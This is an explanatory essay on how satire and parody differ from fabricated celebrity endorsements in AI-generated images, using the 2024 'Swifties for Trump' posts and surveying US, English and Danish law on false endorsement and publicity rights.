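# Parody, satire and false endorsement in image generator policies for real people

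## What satire and fabricated endorsement are, and who decides

AI image generators turn a written description, sometimes with an uploaded photograph, into a picture. They can show a real person doing almost anything. People use them for satire, which ridicules someone in order to criticise, and for fabricated endorsements, which show someone backing a product, candidate or cause they have not backed. Providers, the companies that offer the generators, generally want to allow satire and stop fabricated endorsements. But a single picture can be both, or can change from one to the other as people share it. Something like this happened during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

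### The Swift images of August 2024

On 18 August 2024 Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate, posted images on his social media platform, Truth Social, with the caption "I accept!" They appeared to show the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supporting his campaign. Swift had not endorsed anyone in that election, and in 2020 she had backed Trump's opponent, Joe Biden.

Donald Trump shared pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, most of whom were AI-generated. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump shares AI-generated images of Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him* counts at least 15 AI-generated women. CBS News' *Trump shares fake "Swifties for Trump" images* lists distorted teeth, a belt with no buckle, and lettering that ignored the folds of the cloth as faults in the images. Two of the pictures, however, were real photographs of a college student who supported Trump, wearing the T-shirt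 at a rally in Wisconsin. The post also included a poster of Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, with the words "Taylor wants you to vote for Donald Trump". DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024), a case study from a research group that tracks online disinformation, counts the poster among the AI images, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought ordinary photo editing could also explain it. According to Chopra (2024), in *Taylor Swift endorsing Trump is only one election fake*, Farid found the post as a whole "particularly devious" because it combined real and fake imagery.

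One of the images, the collage of fans in T-shirts, was already labelled as satire when the X account @amuse published it the day before Trump's post. It appeared under a headline about Swifties turning to Trump after a terrorist plot led to the cancellation of Swift's Vienna concerts. The cancellation was real. The New York Sun's *‘Swifties’ Decry ‘Bad Blood’ With Trump After He Posts AI Images* noted the small "satire" mark on the graphic's left side. The graphic also had a watermark naming a sponsor, which The Guardian's *How did Donald Trump end up posting Taylor Swift deepfakes?* (2024) traced to a small Texas non-profit. The Uncle Sam poster came from a different account, which had not labelled it.

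Trump reposted the collage as a screenshot. ABC News' *Trump’s post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement* reported that a small satire label was still there, but that Trump did not make clear whether his own post was a joke. On X, a reader could click through to an account whose bio included "a Dash of Satire and Ai" and, from 19 August, could also read a reply from @amuse explaining that the post was satirical. A screenshot on another platform gave access to neither. In Trump's post, the label appeared alongside an unlabelled poster and two real photographs, so a reader could not easily tell how much of the post it covered. Trump's caption responded to the poster as though Swift had made an offer.

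The collage's creator told CBS News that the post was clearly labelled and that Trump had got "the joke". When asked later about the risk of a lawsuit, Trump replied that "somebody else generated them", according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox Confronts Trump Over Posting Taylor Swift AI Fakes*.

Swift responded on 10 September, in the Instagram post in which she endorsed Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent. She wrote that she had learned of "AI of 'me' falsely endorsing Donald Trump's presidential run", as quoted by CyberScoop, and had concluded that she needed to be open about how she would actually vote. The federal voter registration site drew more than 406,000 visitors in the next 24 hours. So a correction from the person depicted can reach many people, but this one came 23 days after Trump's post and from someone with hundreds of millions of followers. A new wave of AI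 images then attacked Swift for the endorsement she had actually made. DFRLab observed that these images were different in kind from the earlier ones, and that many portrayed her as a communist.

### Satire, parody and fabricated endorsement

Satire is ridicule used to criticise people, institutions or society, whether or not it imitates its target. The communist Swifts fit that description. Parody is narrower: it imitates a work or person in order to comment on that same work or person. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, about how people used AI around the 2024 elections there. A TikTok filter let Taiwanese users replace their own faces with an angry, chiding version of a presidential candidate. This is parody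 because it mocks the candidate by imitation. In India, someone put the faces of two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene in which the characters bemoan their failures. This is satire because it uses the film to mock the leaders, not to comment on the film itself. The distinction can matter a good deal to a US court, though it means little to most viewers.

A fabricated endorsement is an image showing a real person backing a product, candidate or cause that the person has not backed. The definition doesn't depend on the maker's motive or on whether anybody believes the picture, so an image can be both satire and a fabricated endorsement. (False endorsement, by contrast, is the legal claim that a use of someone's identity is likely to make people think the person sponsors or approves something.) Chopra reported that by September 2024 the News Literacy Project, a US non-profit, had listed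 70 social media posts with fake celebrity endorsements or snubs, including one that showed Lady Gaga with a "Trump 2024" sign.

An image is not satire just because its maker calls it that. *Just Joking!*, a report by the human rights group WITNESS and a studio at MIT, collects deepfakes that effectively mock authoritarian rulers, and others whose makers use comedy as "both a sword and a shield" to attack people while escaping blame. The @amuse collage is hard to classify. It may have been a joke among Trump supporters, but it is not obvious whom it ridicules.

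It is also awkward for any rule based on likeness, meaning a recognisable depiction of a person by face, body, voice or other identifying features. The Uncle Sam poster used Swift's likeness, but the women in the collage were invented, so the picture was a claim about the politics of real people that depicted none of them. A public figure is a person widely known through office, fame or part in a public controversy. Swift is plainly one, but the student in the real photographs was hardly one when she put on the T-shirt. Her posts about it had fewer than 1,000 views until large accounts picked them up.

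Daepp and colleagues sort AI depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or denigrates the candidate. They call obvious mockery a "deep roast" and obvious flattery a "soft fake", and reserve "deepfake" for derogatory portrayals in which the use of AI is hidden. The Swift poster does not fit this scheme well. It is promotional and not openly fake, but the category for hidden promotion includes only portrayals that the candidate authorised, such as speeches dubbed into other languages. This gap is understandable in a study of candidates, because a campaign seldom needs to forge its own candidate's approval and has more reason to forge someone else's.

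### Three effects on a viewer

An image of a real person can lead viewers to believe that the event it shows happened (for instance, that these women stood in a crowd wearing these shirts) or that the person endorses something. Either belief can occur without the other. Few people would think that Swift posed in Uncle Sam's hat, but someone who recognises the poster as a montage may still assume it was authorised and conclude that she supports Trump. A fake photograph of an actor leaving a pharmacy may convince viewers that the visit took place without suggesting any endorsement.

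The remaining effect is a change in the viewer's opinion of the person without either belief. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that he aimed for this effect. His team made a flattering picture of a candidate deliberately cartoonish, so that anyone could see it was AI-generated, and thought that people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Other Indian creators also made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid defamation charges and damage to their reputations. Shrivastav's account of what works comes from someone who works in persuasion, and no one measured the effect on voters.

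The nearest experimental evidence comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). In the first experiment, 75 people were warned that a video was a deepfake, then watched it show a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. Another 100 saw a control version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. The warned viewers also thought the official less suitable for public office. Some of them may have disbelieved the warning, but of the 52 who accepted that the video was fake, 28 still relied on its content to conclude that the official was guilty. In a later experiment, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, 15 of 30 did the same.

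Warnings did help. In the second experiment, average perceived guilt was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a specific one. But the results apply only loosely to satirical images. The videos were serious and about invented people, and Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that participants who knew nothing else about the official felt the task required them to treat the story as evidence. Guilt is also a matter of fact, so what persisted was partly a belief about what the official had done, not just a lower opinion of the official.

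Satire exists to change opinions, such as readers' views of a senator, so a provider that tried to prevent this effect would have to prevent satire. The stronger grounds for refusing an image are therefore the false beliefs it may create about events and endorsements. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, drew a similar line when discussing the Swift images in Berkman Klein Center's *Deliberately designed to deceive* (2024). She said that a political cartoon no one takes for fact is allowed, but that it is "very hard to define" where cartooning stops and a violation of someone's rights begins. Clark and Lewandowsky's work raises doubt about how cleanly changed opinions can be separated from false beliefs, since a viewer can accept that a picture is fake and still believe what it implied.

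### What the user, provider, platform and viewer know

No single party knows all the facts that determine which of these effects an image has. The user who requests the image knows why, and usually knows its caption and intended audience, but does not control what happens to it afterwards. For example, @amuse could label the collage but could not decide what Trump would put beside it.

The provider sees the request and the result. OpenAI, for example, checks the written prompt, any uploaded images and the finished picture before showing it, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). These checks must be automated because people create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, a company figure that The Next Web reported in September 2026. The provider usually cannot see the later caption, audience or use. If the provider releases the model for people to run on their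 own computers, it does not see the prompt either.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the general problem. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, which the model writing the text has no access to, so the model can only refuse all such emails, including honest marketing, or write them all. Many pictures raise the same problem. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI showed Chopra that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, would make a fake photo of Swift fans from a one-line request for a woman at an outdoor rally in a "Swifties for Trump" T-shirt. A satirist, a propagandist and a reporter testing the software could all type that line. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some content is harmful whatever its use, and that a provider running its own model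 can review an account's whole history, which reveals more than one prompt does.

A platform, the service on which people post and spread images, has much of the information the provider lacks, including the caption, account, replies, view count and complaints. However, it may not know where an image came from. Provenance data, machine-readable information about an image's origin, is meant to show this, but people can strip it from a file, and OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, resizing and screenshots can also destroy it. An invisible watermark in the image itself may last longer. Even when a signal is detected, OpenAI's help pages explain, it does not identify who made an image or why, or confirm that its context is right. A platform may therefore learn that the T-shirts are synthetic without knowing whether they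 are a joke. Where one owner controls both the image generator and the platform, as Musk did with Grok and X, someone could in principle connect the prompt to the post.

The viewer has the picture, the latest caption and whatever he or she already knows, which varies enormously. Michigan Public (2024) reported that many of the AI images Trump's supporters share are jokes for people who are already fans, and do not seem meant to be taken literally. A Swift fan who remembered her criticism of Trump would have doubted the poster. Someone who knew neither her politics nor the account's habits had much less to judge it by. In *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*, anlen and Cizek argue that satire relies on shared knowledge of what is real. When an image spreads beyond its first audience, some of that knowledge is lost. An official source no longer settles whether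 an image is real either, as Index on Censorship (2025) found AI-made propaganda on the Trump administration's government accounts.

The person in the picture knows for certain whether an endorsement is genuine, but has no say in this chain of decisions unless somebody provides one. OpenAI has moved towards providing one. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a March 2025 post in the newsletter Reservoir Samples, that AI lab employees should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create, and that OpenAI would let anyone its models could depict opt out. In October of that year, Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter objected to videos of King that users had made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video app. The company paused such videos and went further in principle, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that public figures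 and their families "should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. That control would deal with most fabricated endorsements, but it would also let senators forbid cartoons of themselves.

### Four specimen images

Four invented images make these conflicts concrete. Each shows a real, recognisable public figure who did not agree to the picture.

The puppet cartoon is a drawing of a senator as a puppet, with an oil executive working the strings.

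The supplement photo is photorealistic, meaning it looks like a photograph of a real event. It shows a well-known actor holding up a dietary supplement with a legible brand name, and a slogan accompanies the picture. The actor has never endorsed the supplement.

The candidate photo is also photorealistic and shows a famous singer wearing the T-shirt of a political candidate whom the singer has not endorsed. A small mark on the image reads "satire". The photo resembles the @amuse collage, except that here the celebrity is the one wearing the shirt.

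The mock advertisement is photorealistic and shows a billionaire selling an absurd product. The product is a joke at the billionaire's expense. The advertisement has no label, so a viewer can judge whether it is real only by the product's absurdity.

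## Testing whether an image implies endorsement in law

No US statute bans fabricated endorsements as such, but people shown in one usually have two claims to consider. A false-endorsement claim depends on what viewers are likely to believe, while a right-of-publicity claim depends on how somebody used the person's identity and can succeed even if the image fooled nobody.

### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

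The false-endorsement claim comes from section 43(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. A defendant is liable for using a name, symbol, device or misleading representation in commerce, in connection with goods or services, if the use is likely to confuse people about whether someone else sponsors or approves what the defendant offers. Courts apply the statute to celebrities, whom it does not mention, by treating a well-known identity as something like a trademark. The claimant need not prove that the defendant meant to deceive or that anyone bought anything by mistake. Misled viewers cannot sue, and the claim fails without a link to goods or services, no matter how many people the image misleads.

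The leading cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. They all predate AI image generators but are useful here because none of the celebrities had posed for the advertiser.

In 1988 a radio advertisement for Doritos used a sound-alike of Tom Waits, a singer who had publicly refused to do commercials. The jingle echoed his song "Step Right Up", which is itself a parody of sales patter. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the court decided that imitating a distinctive voice can be false endorsement, and that a celebrity can sue an advertiser without being its competitor. It upheld $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for the misappropriation of Waits's voice, but struck out a further $100,000 in damages under the Lanham Act because it paid him twice for the same harm.

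In *White v. Samsung* (1992), Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued over a magazine advertisement for Samsung video recorders. It showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the show, with a caption dated 2012 that called it the longest-running game show. The court left the question of confusion about endorsement to a jury, which it said could reasonably find confusion likely. It rejected Samsung's parody defence because the joke was there to sell video recorders. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

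In *Wendt v. Host* (1997), the defendant had a licence from Paramount to run airport bars modelled on the television series *Cheers*, and installed two robot customers in them. The actors who had played Norm and Cliff argued that the robots looked like them. The court decided that an actor who plays a character keeps control over the commercial use of his own face, and that a jury should compare the robots with the men. The same dispute can arise when a prompt names only a fictional character and the image generator produces the actor's face.

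*Downing v. Abercrombie* (2001) is the closest of the four to a T-shirt picture. Abercrombie & Fitch printed a genuine 1965 photograph of surfers at a competition in its catalogue, named them, and sold copies of the shirts they were wearing. The surfers had really worn the shirts, but had endorsed nothing. The court sent the case back for trial because the lower court had not properly weighed the evidence of confusion. It set out eight factors, which adapt the ordinary trademark test to celebrities:

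1. how well the product's intended customers know the claimant
2. how closely the claimant's fame relates to the product
3. how similar the likeness is to the claimant
4. evidence of actual confusion
5. the marketing channels
6. how much care buyers are likely to take
7. the defendant's intent in choosing the claimant
8. the likelihood that the product lines will expand

No factor is decisive, and courts give more weight to some than to others. AI generation probably matters most to the third factor, resemblance, and the seventh, intent. The robots in *White* and *Wendt* left room to dispute the resemblance, but a photorealistic image seldom does. An advertiser who typed an actor's name into a prompt can hardly argue that the resemblance was an accident.

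### Measuring confusion with a survey

Evidence of actual confusion often comes from a survey that one party commissioned. Suppose a company uses the mock advertisement to promote itself and the billionaire sues. An expert shows the advertisement to 200 people and asks who, if anyone, approved or sponsored it. Fifty-four of them (27%) name the billionaire or one of the billionaire's businesses.

Some of those answers have nothing to do with the face in the picture, because some people guess and others associate odd gadgets with a famous entrepreneur. To measure this, the expert shows another 200 people a control, the same advertisement with an unknown person in the billionaire's place. If 18 of them (9%) still name the billionaire, the expert subtracts that rate, leaving net confusion of 27 − 9 = 18 percentage points. With groups of this size, sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval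 of roughly 11 to 25 points.

A survey's result depends a good deal on its control, which should keep everything except the disputed feature. When Bob Marley's heirs sued over T-shirts with his picture on them, the control shirt in their survey showed an unknown man with dreadlocks. A blank shirt would have been a worse control because it would have removed the picture as well as the celebrity. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict for the heirs in 2015.

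Courts have set no fixed threshold for survey results. In *Exxon v. Texas Motor Exchange* (1980), an appeals court accepted about 15% as support for a finding of confusion. In *Mutual of Omaha v. Novak* (1987), about 10% was enough, on T-shirts reading "Mutant of Omaha" that protested against nuclear weapons. In *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft* (1983), 7.6% counted against the claimant. The court in *Sara Lee v. Kayser-Roth* (1996) reviewed such cases and concluded that results well below 10% clearly favour the defendant. A net figure of 18 points would therefore help the billionaire, but would be unlikely to win the case without support from the other factors. These cases concerned brands rather than faces, and older surveys often had no control, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with a net figure.

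The wording of a survey question can matter more than the sample. *Anheuser-Busch v. Balducci* (1994) concerned a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" on the back of a humour magazine. Only 6% of the people surveyed thought it was a real Anheuser-Busch advertisement, but 58% thought its makers needed permission to use the Michelob name. The second question partly measures what people believe about trademark law. Similarly, a respondent who thinks all celebrity pictures require permission may assume that the celebrity approved any picture, even an obviously insulting one.

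A survey also tests only the version of an image that it shows respondents. Respondents who saw the @amuse collage with its original headline would not have been judging Trump's repost of it.

### The right of publicity

A right of publicity claim does not require confusion. An advertiser who uses an actor's photograph with a caption denying any connection to the actor may dispel any false impression of endorsement and still owe the actor money.

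California has two versions of the right of publicity. Civil Code section 3344 covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell them, without consent. The minimum award is $750, and the claimant can also recover the profits from the use. The common-law right is broader because it protects identity in general against use to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise". In *White*, the robot was not White's likeness under section 3344, but her common-law claim survived because the scene as a whole identified her. Section 3344 also exempts uses in connection with news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns, so it offers little protection to a singer whose face appears in campaign material.

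New York has no common-law right of publicity for living people. Sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law prohibit using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York court applied them to an advertisement featuring a Jacqueline Onassis look-alike, so they probably cover a synthetic double too.

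Tennessee went furthest in making the companies that build the tools liable. Its ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, adds voice to the existing protection for name and likeness. It also creates liability for offering software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is producing an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The maker of an app built to undress or impersonate a named star would plainly be at risk. The maker of a general image generator has a good argument that likenesses are a small part of what it does, although a claimant could reply that a particular feature, such as one for inserting faces, is a separate tool with its own primary purpose. The Act preserves uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire and parody.

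### The NO FAKES Act

Congress is considering a nationwide right against digital replicas, which would also not depend on confusion. The NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to an announcement from the office of its co-sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). It went onto the Senate calendar six days later, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. The bill has a House companion but is not law. Lawmakers were still debating it when Galindo (2026), in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, reported on a Hollywood agent's appeal for the bill on 21 November.

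The committee replaced the text first introduced with a substitute from Senators Blackburn and Coons. That substitute, U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual, in a work where that individual did not actually appear. The definition also covers real recordings and images that have been materially altered. The bill therefore does not cover a drawn caricature. The basic violation is making a replica available to the public without authorisation, even if nothing is sold or advertised. A defendant must know that the image is an unauthorised replica or wilfully avoid knowing, except that online services have their own rules. An individual found liable would owe at least $5,000 per work.

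The bill excludes replicas used "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". It also excludes replicas in advertisements for such works if the replica is relevant to the work advertised. The separate exclusion for documentary and biographical works does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the work is authentic, but the satire exclusion has no such condition. A realistic satirical image that fools some viewers could therefore still qualify, and the argument would be about whether the satire was "bona fide". No exclusion applies to sexually explicit replicas.

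Disclosing that the replica was AI-generated or unauthorised would not be a defence. A "satire" label is not quite either of those disclosures, and a defendant could presumably offer it as evidence that the satire was genuine.

Performers' unions argue that a performer's face and voice are a livelihood, and that existing state laws protect them unevenly. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told senators in April 2024 about a deepfake of himself. Somebody made it during the vote to ratify the contract that ended the 2023 actors' strike, and it showed him urging members to reject the contract. Because the fake endorsement didn't promote a product, a Lanham Act claim would have been difficult. Support for legislation extends well beyond the unions, and IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists OpenAI,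 Disney and the major record industry bodies among the backers of the earlier Senate bill.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that it would add a layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of AI replicas. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, also raised First Amendment concerns at the committee session, though the vote was unanimous.

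The critics' case is stronger on the procedure than on the definitions. A person who wants an image removed sends the platform a notice stating a good-faith belief that it is an unauthorised replica and that no exclusion applies. To avoid liability, the platform must then take the image down as soon as is feasible. A satirist who objects must sign a notarised statement under penalty of perjury, supply contact details and accept a federal court's jurisdiction. The platform may still decline to restore the image, and if it does restore it, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about the week's news is out of date. Both sides face a penalty of at least $25,000 for knowing misrepresentation, which under the U.S. Senate text includes failing to consider the exclusions in good faith. The penalty should deter some abusive notices, but a satirist would have to sue to collect it.

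According to S&P Global, the bill would preserve existing state laws on digital replicas, including those described above, but pre-empt future ones.

### Federal Trade Commission rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law for the public, so it can act whether or not the celebrity sues. Its Endorsement Guides define an endorsement as any promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The Guides explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices but carry no penalties of their own.

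A rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, does carry penalties. It prohibits businesses from creating false celebrity testimonials, and from spreading such testimonials about their own products if they knew or should have known they were false. A depiction of a person's likeness alone can count as a testimonial if consumers are likely to believe it reflects a well-known person's experience of the product. The supplement photo could meet that definition even if it doesn't quote the actor.

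The FTC's impersonation rule, also from 2024, covers false claims of endorsement by governments, businesses and their officers. That may include a billionaire who runs a company, but it leaves out most actors and singers. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to all individuals, and to companies that supply tools they have reason to know customers will use to impersonate people. The proposal had not been adopted a year later.

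The FTC has also changed its position on companies that make AI tools. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate detailed fake reviews, and obtained an order against the company. It set the order aside in December 2025. A provider whose product has many honest uses now seems less likely to face FTC action than an advertiser does.

### England and Denmark

English law has no right of publicity, so a celebrity must rely on passing off, a claim against traders who misrepresent their goods as someone else's or as having someone else's approval. *Irvine v Talksport* concerned an image much like one an AI generator could produce. A radio station took a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone, edited it to show him holding a radio marked "Talk Radio", and sent it to potential advertisers. The High Court decided in 2002 that passing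 off covers false endorsement. The claimant must show that they had a significant reputation at the time and that a "not insignificant" part of the defendant's market understood the message as an endorsement. In 2003 the Court of Appeal raised the damages from £2,000 to £25,000 to reflect the fee Irvine would have charged.

*Fenty v Arcadia* shows how much implied endorsement depends on context. The clothing chain Topshop had licensed a photograph of the singer Rihanna from the photographer and sold a T-shirt with it on. The Court of Appeal ruled for Rihanna in 2015, but said that selling a shirt with a celebrity's picture is not in itself passing off. Topshop had previously publicised its connections with Rihanna, and the photograph resembled publicity for a recent album, so her fans were likely to think that she had approved the shirt. One judge thought the case was close to the borderline.

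Denmark already treats using someone's picture in marketing without their consent as bad marketing practice, but that rule covers only commercial uses. The government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which the Ministry of Culture prepared after a cross-party agreement in June 2025, would go further by prohibiting making realistic digital imitations of anyone's physical characteristics available to the public without consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. As in the American bill, the claimant would not have to show confusion, commercial use or fame.

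The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's notes include reputation among those interests, which is awkward because much satire aims to damage a reputation. A question in the Danish parliament, Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, raised the think tank Justitia's concern that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation" and that the limit could leave satirists unsure what the law allows.

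The original start date of 1 July 2026 has passed. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the New Year. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that the bill keeps both the satire exemption and the misinformation limit. Stampe acknowledged that the line would be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. Stampe, who had been the subject of a manipulated video, told B.T. that seeing it was a violation even if it might have said "satire" at the end.

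The bill mainly aims to make such images illegal content, so that people can report them under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle such reports. Platforms would therefore make many of the first decisions. The 2025 agreement included no specific right to compensation, as Stones Law's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes* notes, though general Danish civil law would still apply. Cyprus has moved faster, adopting a similar right in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

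### When the user, advertiser or provider is liable

The advertiser is the easiest party to hold liable in almost all of these systems. It publishes the image to sell something, and an honest belief that the picture was licensed is no defense under the Lanham Act. Users who make an image and post it for friends have usually not used it in connection with goods or services, so they face little risk under the Lanham Act or New York's statute. That changes if they sell prints, earn a commission on a product the image promotes, or work for its seller. The NO FAKES Act and the Danish bill would cover ordinary users because neither requires commercial use.

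The provider's liability is much less certain. Under the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Inwood v. Ives*, a company contributes to someone else's trademark infringement if it induces the infringement or keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) added that general awareness of misuse is not enough. If courts apply these cases to image generators, a provider would not be liable merely because some customers fake endorsements. It would be in a weaker position if an actor's lawyers identified an account faking the actor's endorsement in supplement advertisements and the provider kept serving that account. Advertising the generator with unlicensed celebrity pictures would expose the provider to direct liability.

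The NO FAKES Act would make providers liable for tools that they primarily design or market to replicate specifically identified people without authorisation, or that have little other commercial purpose. Supplying any other tool would not by itself make a provider liable for the replicas users publish. A company that also runs a public feed, as X does alongside Grok, would still have a platform's duties for what appears there.

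The other large uncertainty is whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects image generators. The law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. This protection easily covers a platform that hosts a user's upload, but a generator draws the picture itself. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court decided the case without resolving the point.

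Providers can argue that the user supplied whatever made the image unlawful. The Ninth Circuit's test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) is whether a service materially contributed to the illegality. A user who requests a named actor holding a named supplement has supplied most of what makes the image unlawful, but the provider's argument looks weak if the user asks for "a celebrity recommending my vitamins" and leaves the choice of face to the model.

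Section 230 may not protect even a provider that qualifies for it, because the statute does not limit intellectual property law. Courts generally let trademark claims proceed under this exception, and false endorsement is close to trademark infringement. They disagree about state publicity rights, so whether such a claim can proceed could depend on where it is filed. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, confined the exception to federal intellectual property law, so Section 230 can still bar state publicity claims there. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a case about a newsreader's photograph in a dating advertisement, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that the exception also covers state intellectual property law.

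### The four specimens

The puppet cartoon does not imply endorsement under the test. It is an accusation that the senator serves the oil industry, and it does not suggest that the senator approves of the cartoon or of anything its publisher sells. The result would be the same if an environmental charity printed it on a fundraising letter, because hardly anyone would think the senator was asking for the money, even though the letter would be commercial in a sense.

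The supplement photo easily meets the test for implied endorsement if the seller uses it. The actor is well known, the likeness is exact, people buy supplements without much investigation, and the brand name makes clear what the actor appears to be recommending. *Irvine* involved nearly the same edit. The actor could also bring a right-of-publicity claim, and the FTC could pursue the seller. If a user with no connection to the seller made the photo as a prank, viewers might draw the same conclusion, but the actor's Lanham Act claim would be much weaker.

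The candidate photo conveys an endorsement just as clearly, since a campaign T-shirt has little other meaning. The small "satire" mark is probably weak evidence of what viewers understand. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a New York federal court found that a small-print credit for a celebrity double did not stop an advertisement from suggesting that Woody Allen endorsed a chain of video shops.

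It is harder to decide whether a campaign supplies "services". When Jackson Browne sued over the use of his song "Running on Empty" in an advertisement supporting John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, a California federal court let the false-endorsement claim proceed, and the parties settled. Other courts have interpreted the requirement more narrowly, especially where the speaker is expressing an opinion rather than raising money or recruiting. If a supporter with no link to the campaign posts the photo, the singer may have no good federal claim. The singer would have a better claim under the NO FAKES Act or the Danish bill, unless a court accepted that the picture was satire.

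A court could rule either way on the mock advertisement. If the product is absurd enough, few people will infer that the billionaire sells it, and if it does not exist, there may be no goods for the billionaire to endorse. But billionaires sometimes sell absurd products, and a survey might well find the same 18 points of net confusion as in the example above. The business of whoever posts the image matters as much as the survey result. A comedian who posts it as a joke has a strong position, but a razor company that posts it with its logo in the corner is in a position much like Samsung's, and could lose a publicity claim even if everyone understood that the image was a joke.

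## Testing whether parody or satire protects the image

An image that implies an endorsement may still be lawful in the United States, because the First Amendment limits what people can recover from those who mock them. But there is no general parody defence. Courts apply one rule to claims about reputation and hurt feelings, another to false endorsement and several to the right of publicity, so an image can pass one test and fail another.

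### *Hustler v. Falwell*

The leading American case concerned a mock advertisement. The liqueur brand Campari had run magazine advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time", a deliberate double meaning in interviews about first tasting Campari. In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* copied the layout, added a photograph of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, and invented an interview in which Falwell's first time was a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the page as fiction.

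Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because it found that nobody could reasonably understand the page as describing actual facts about Falwell. It still awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1988 without dissent. It ruled that public figures cannot recover for emotional distress over a caricature of this kind unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice". Falwell had argued that the page was too outrageous to deserve the same protection as a political cartoon. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that it was at best a "distant cousin" of the great political cartoons. But he doubted that any principled standard could separate them, and thought that a rule against outrageousness would let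 jurors punish whatever they disliked.

The Court mentioned the disclaimer when describing the page but relied on the jury's finding about whether the story was believable. The story was probably too extreme to believe even without the disclaimer.

### Actual malice

Actual malice means publishing a false statement while knowing that it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is, and has nothing to do with spite. A public figure who sues over a believable falsehood must prove actual malice as well as the falsehood itself. The Supreme Court requires this because errors are inevitable in free debate, and publishers who had to pay for every error would avoid criticising public figures.

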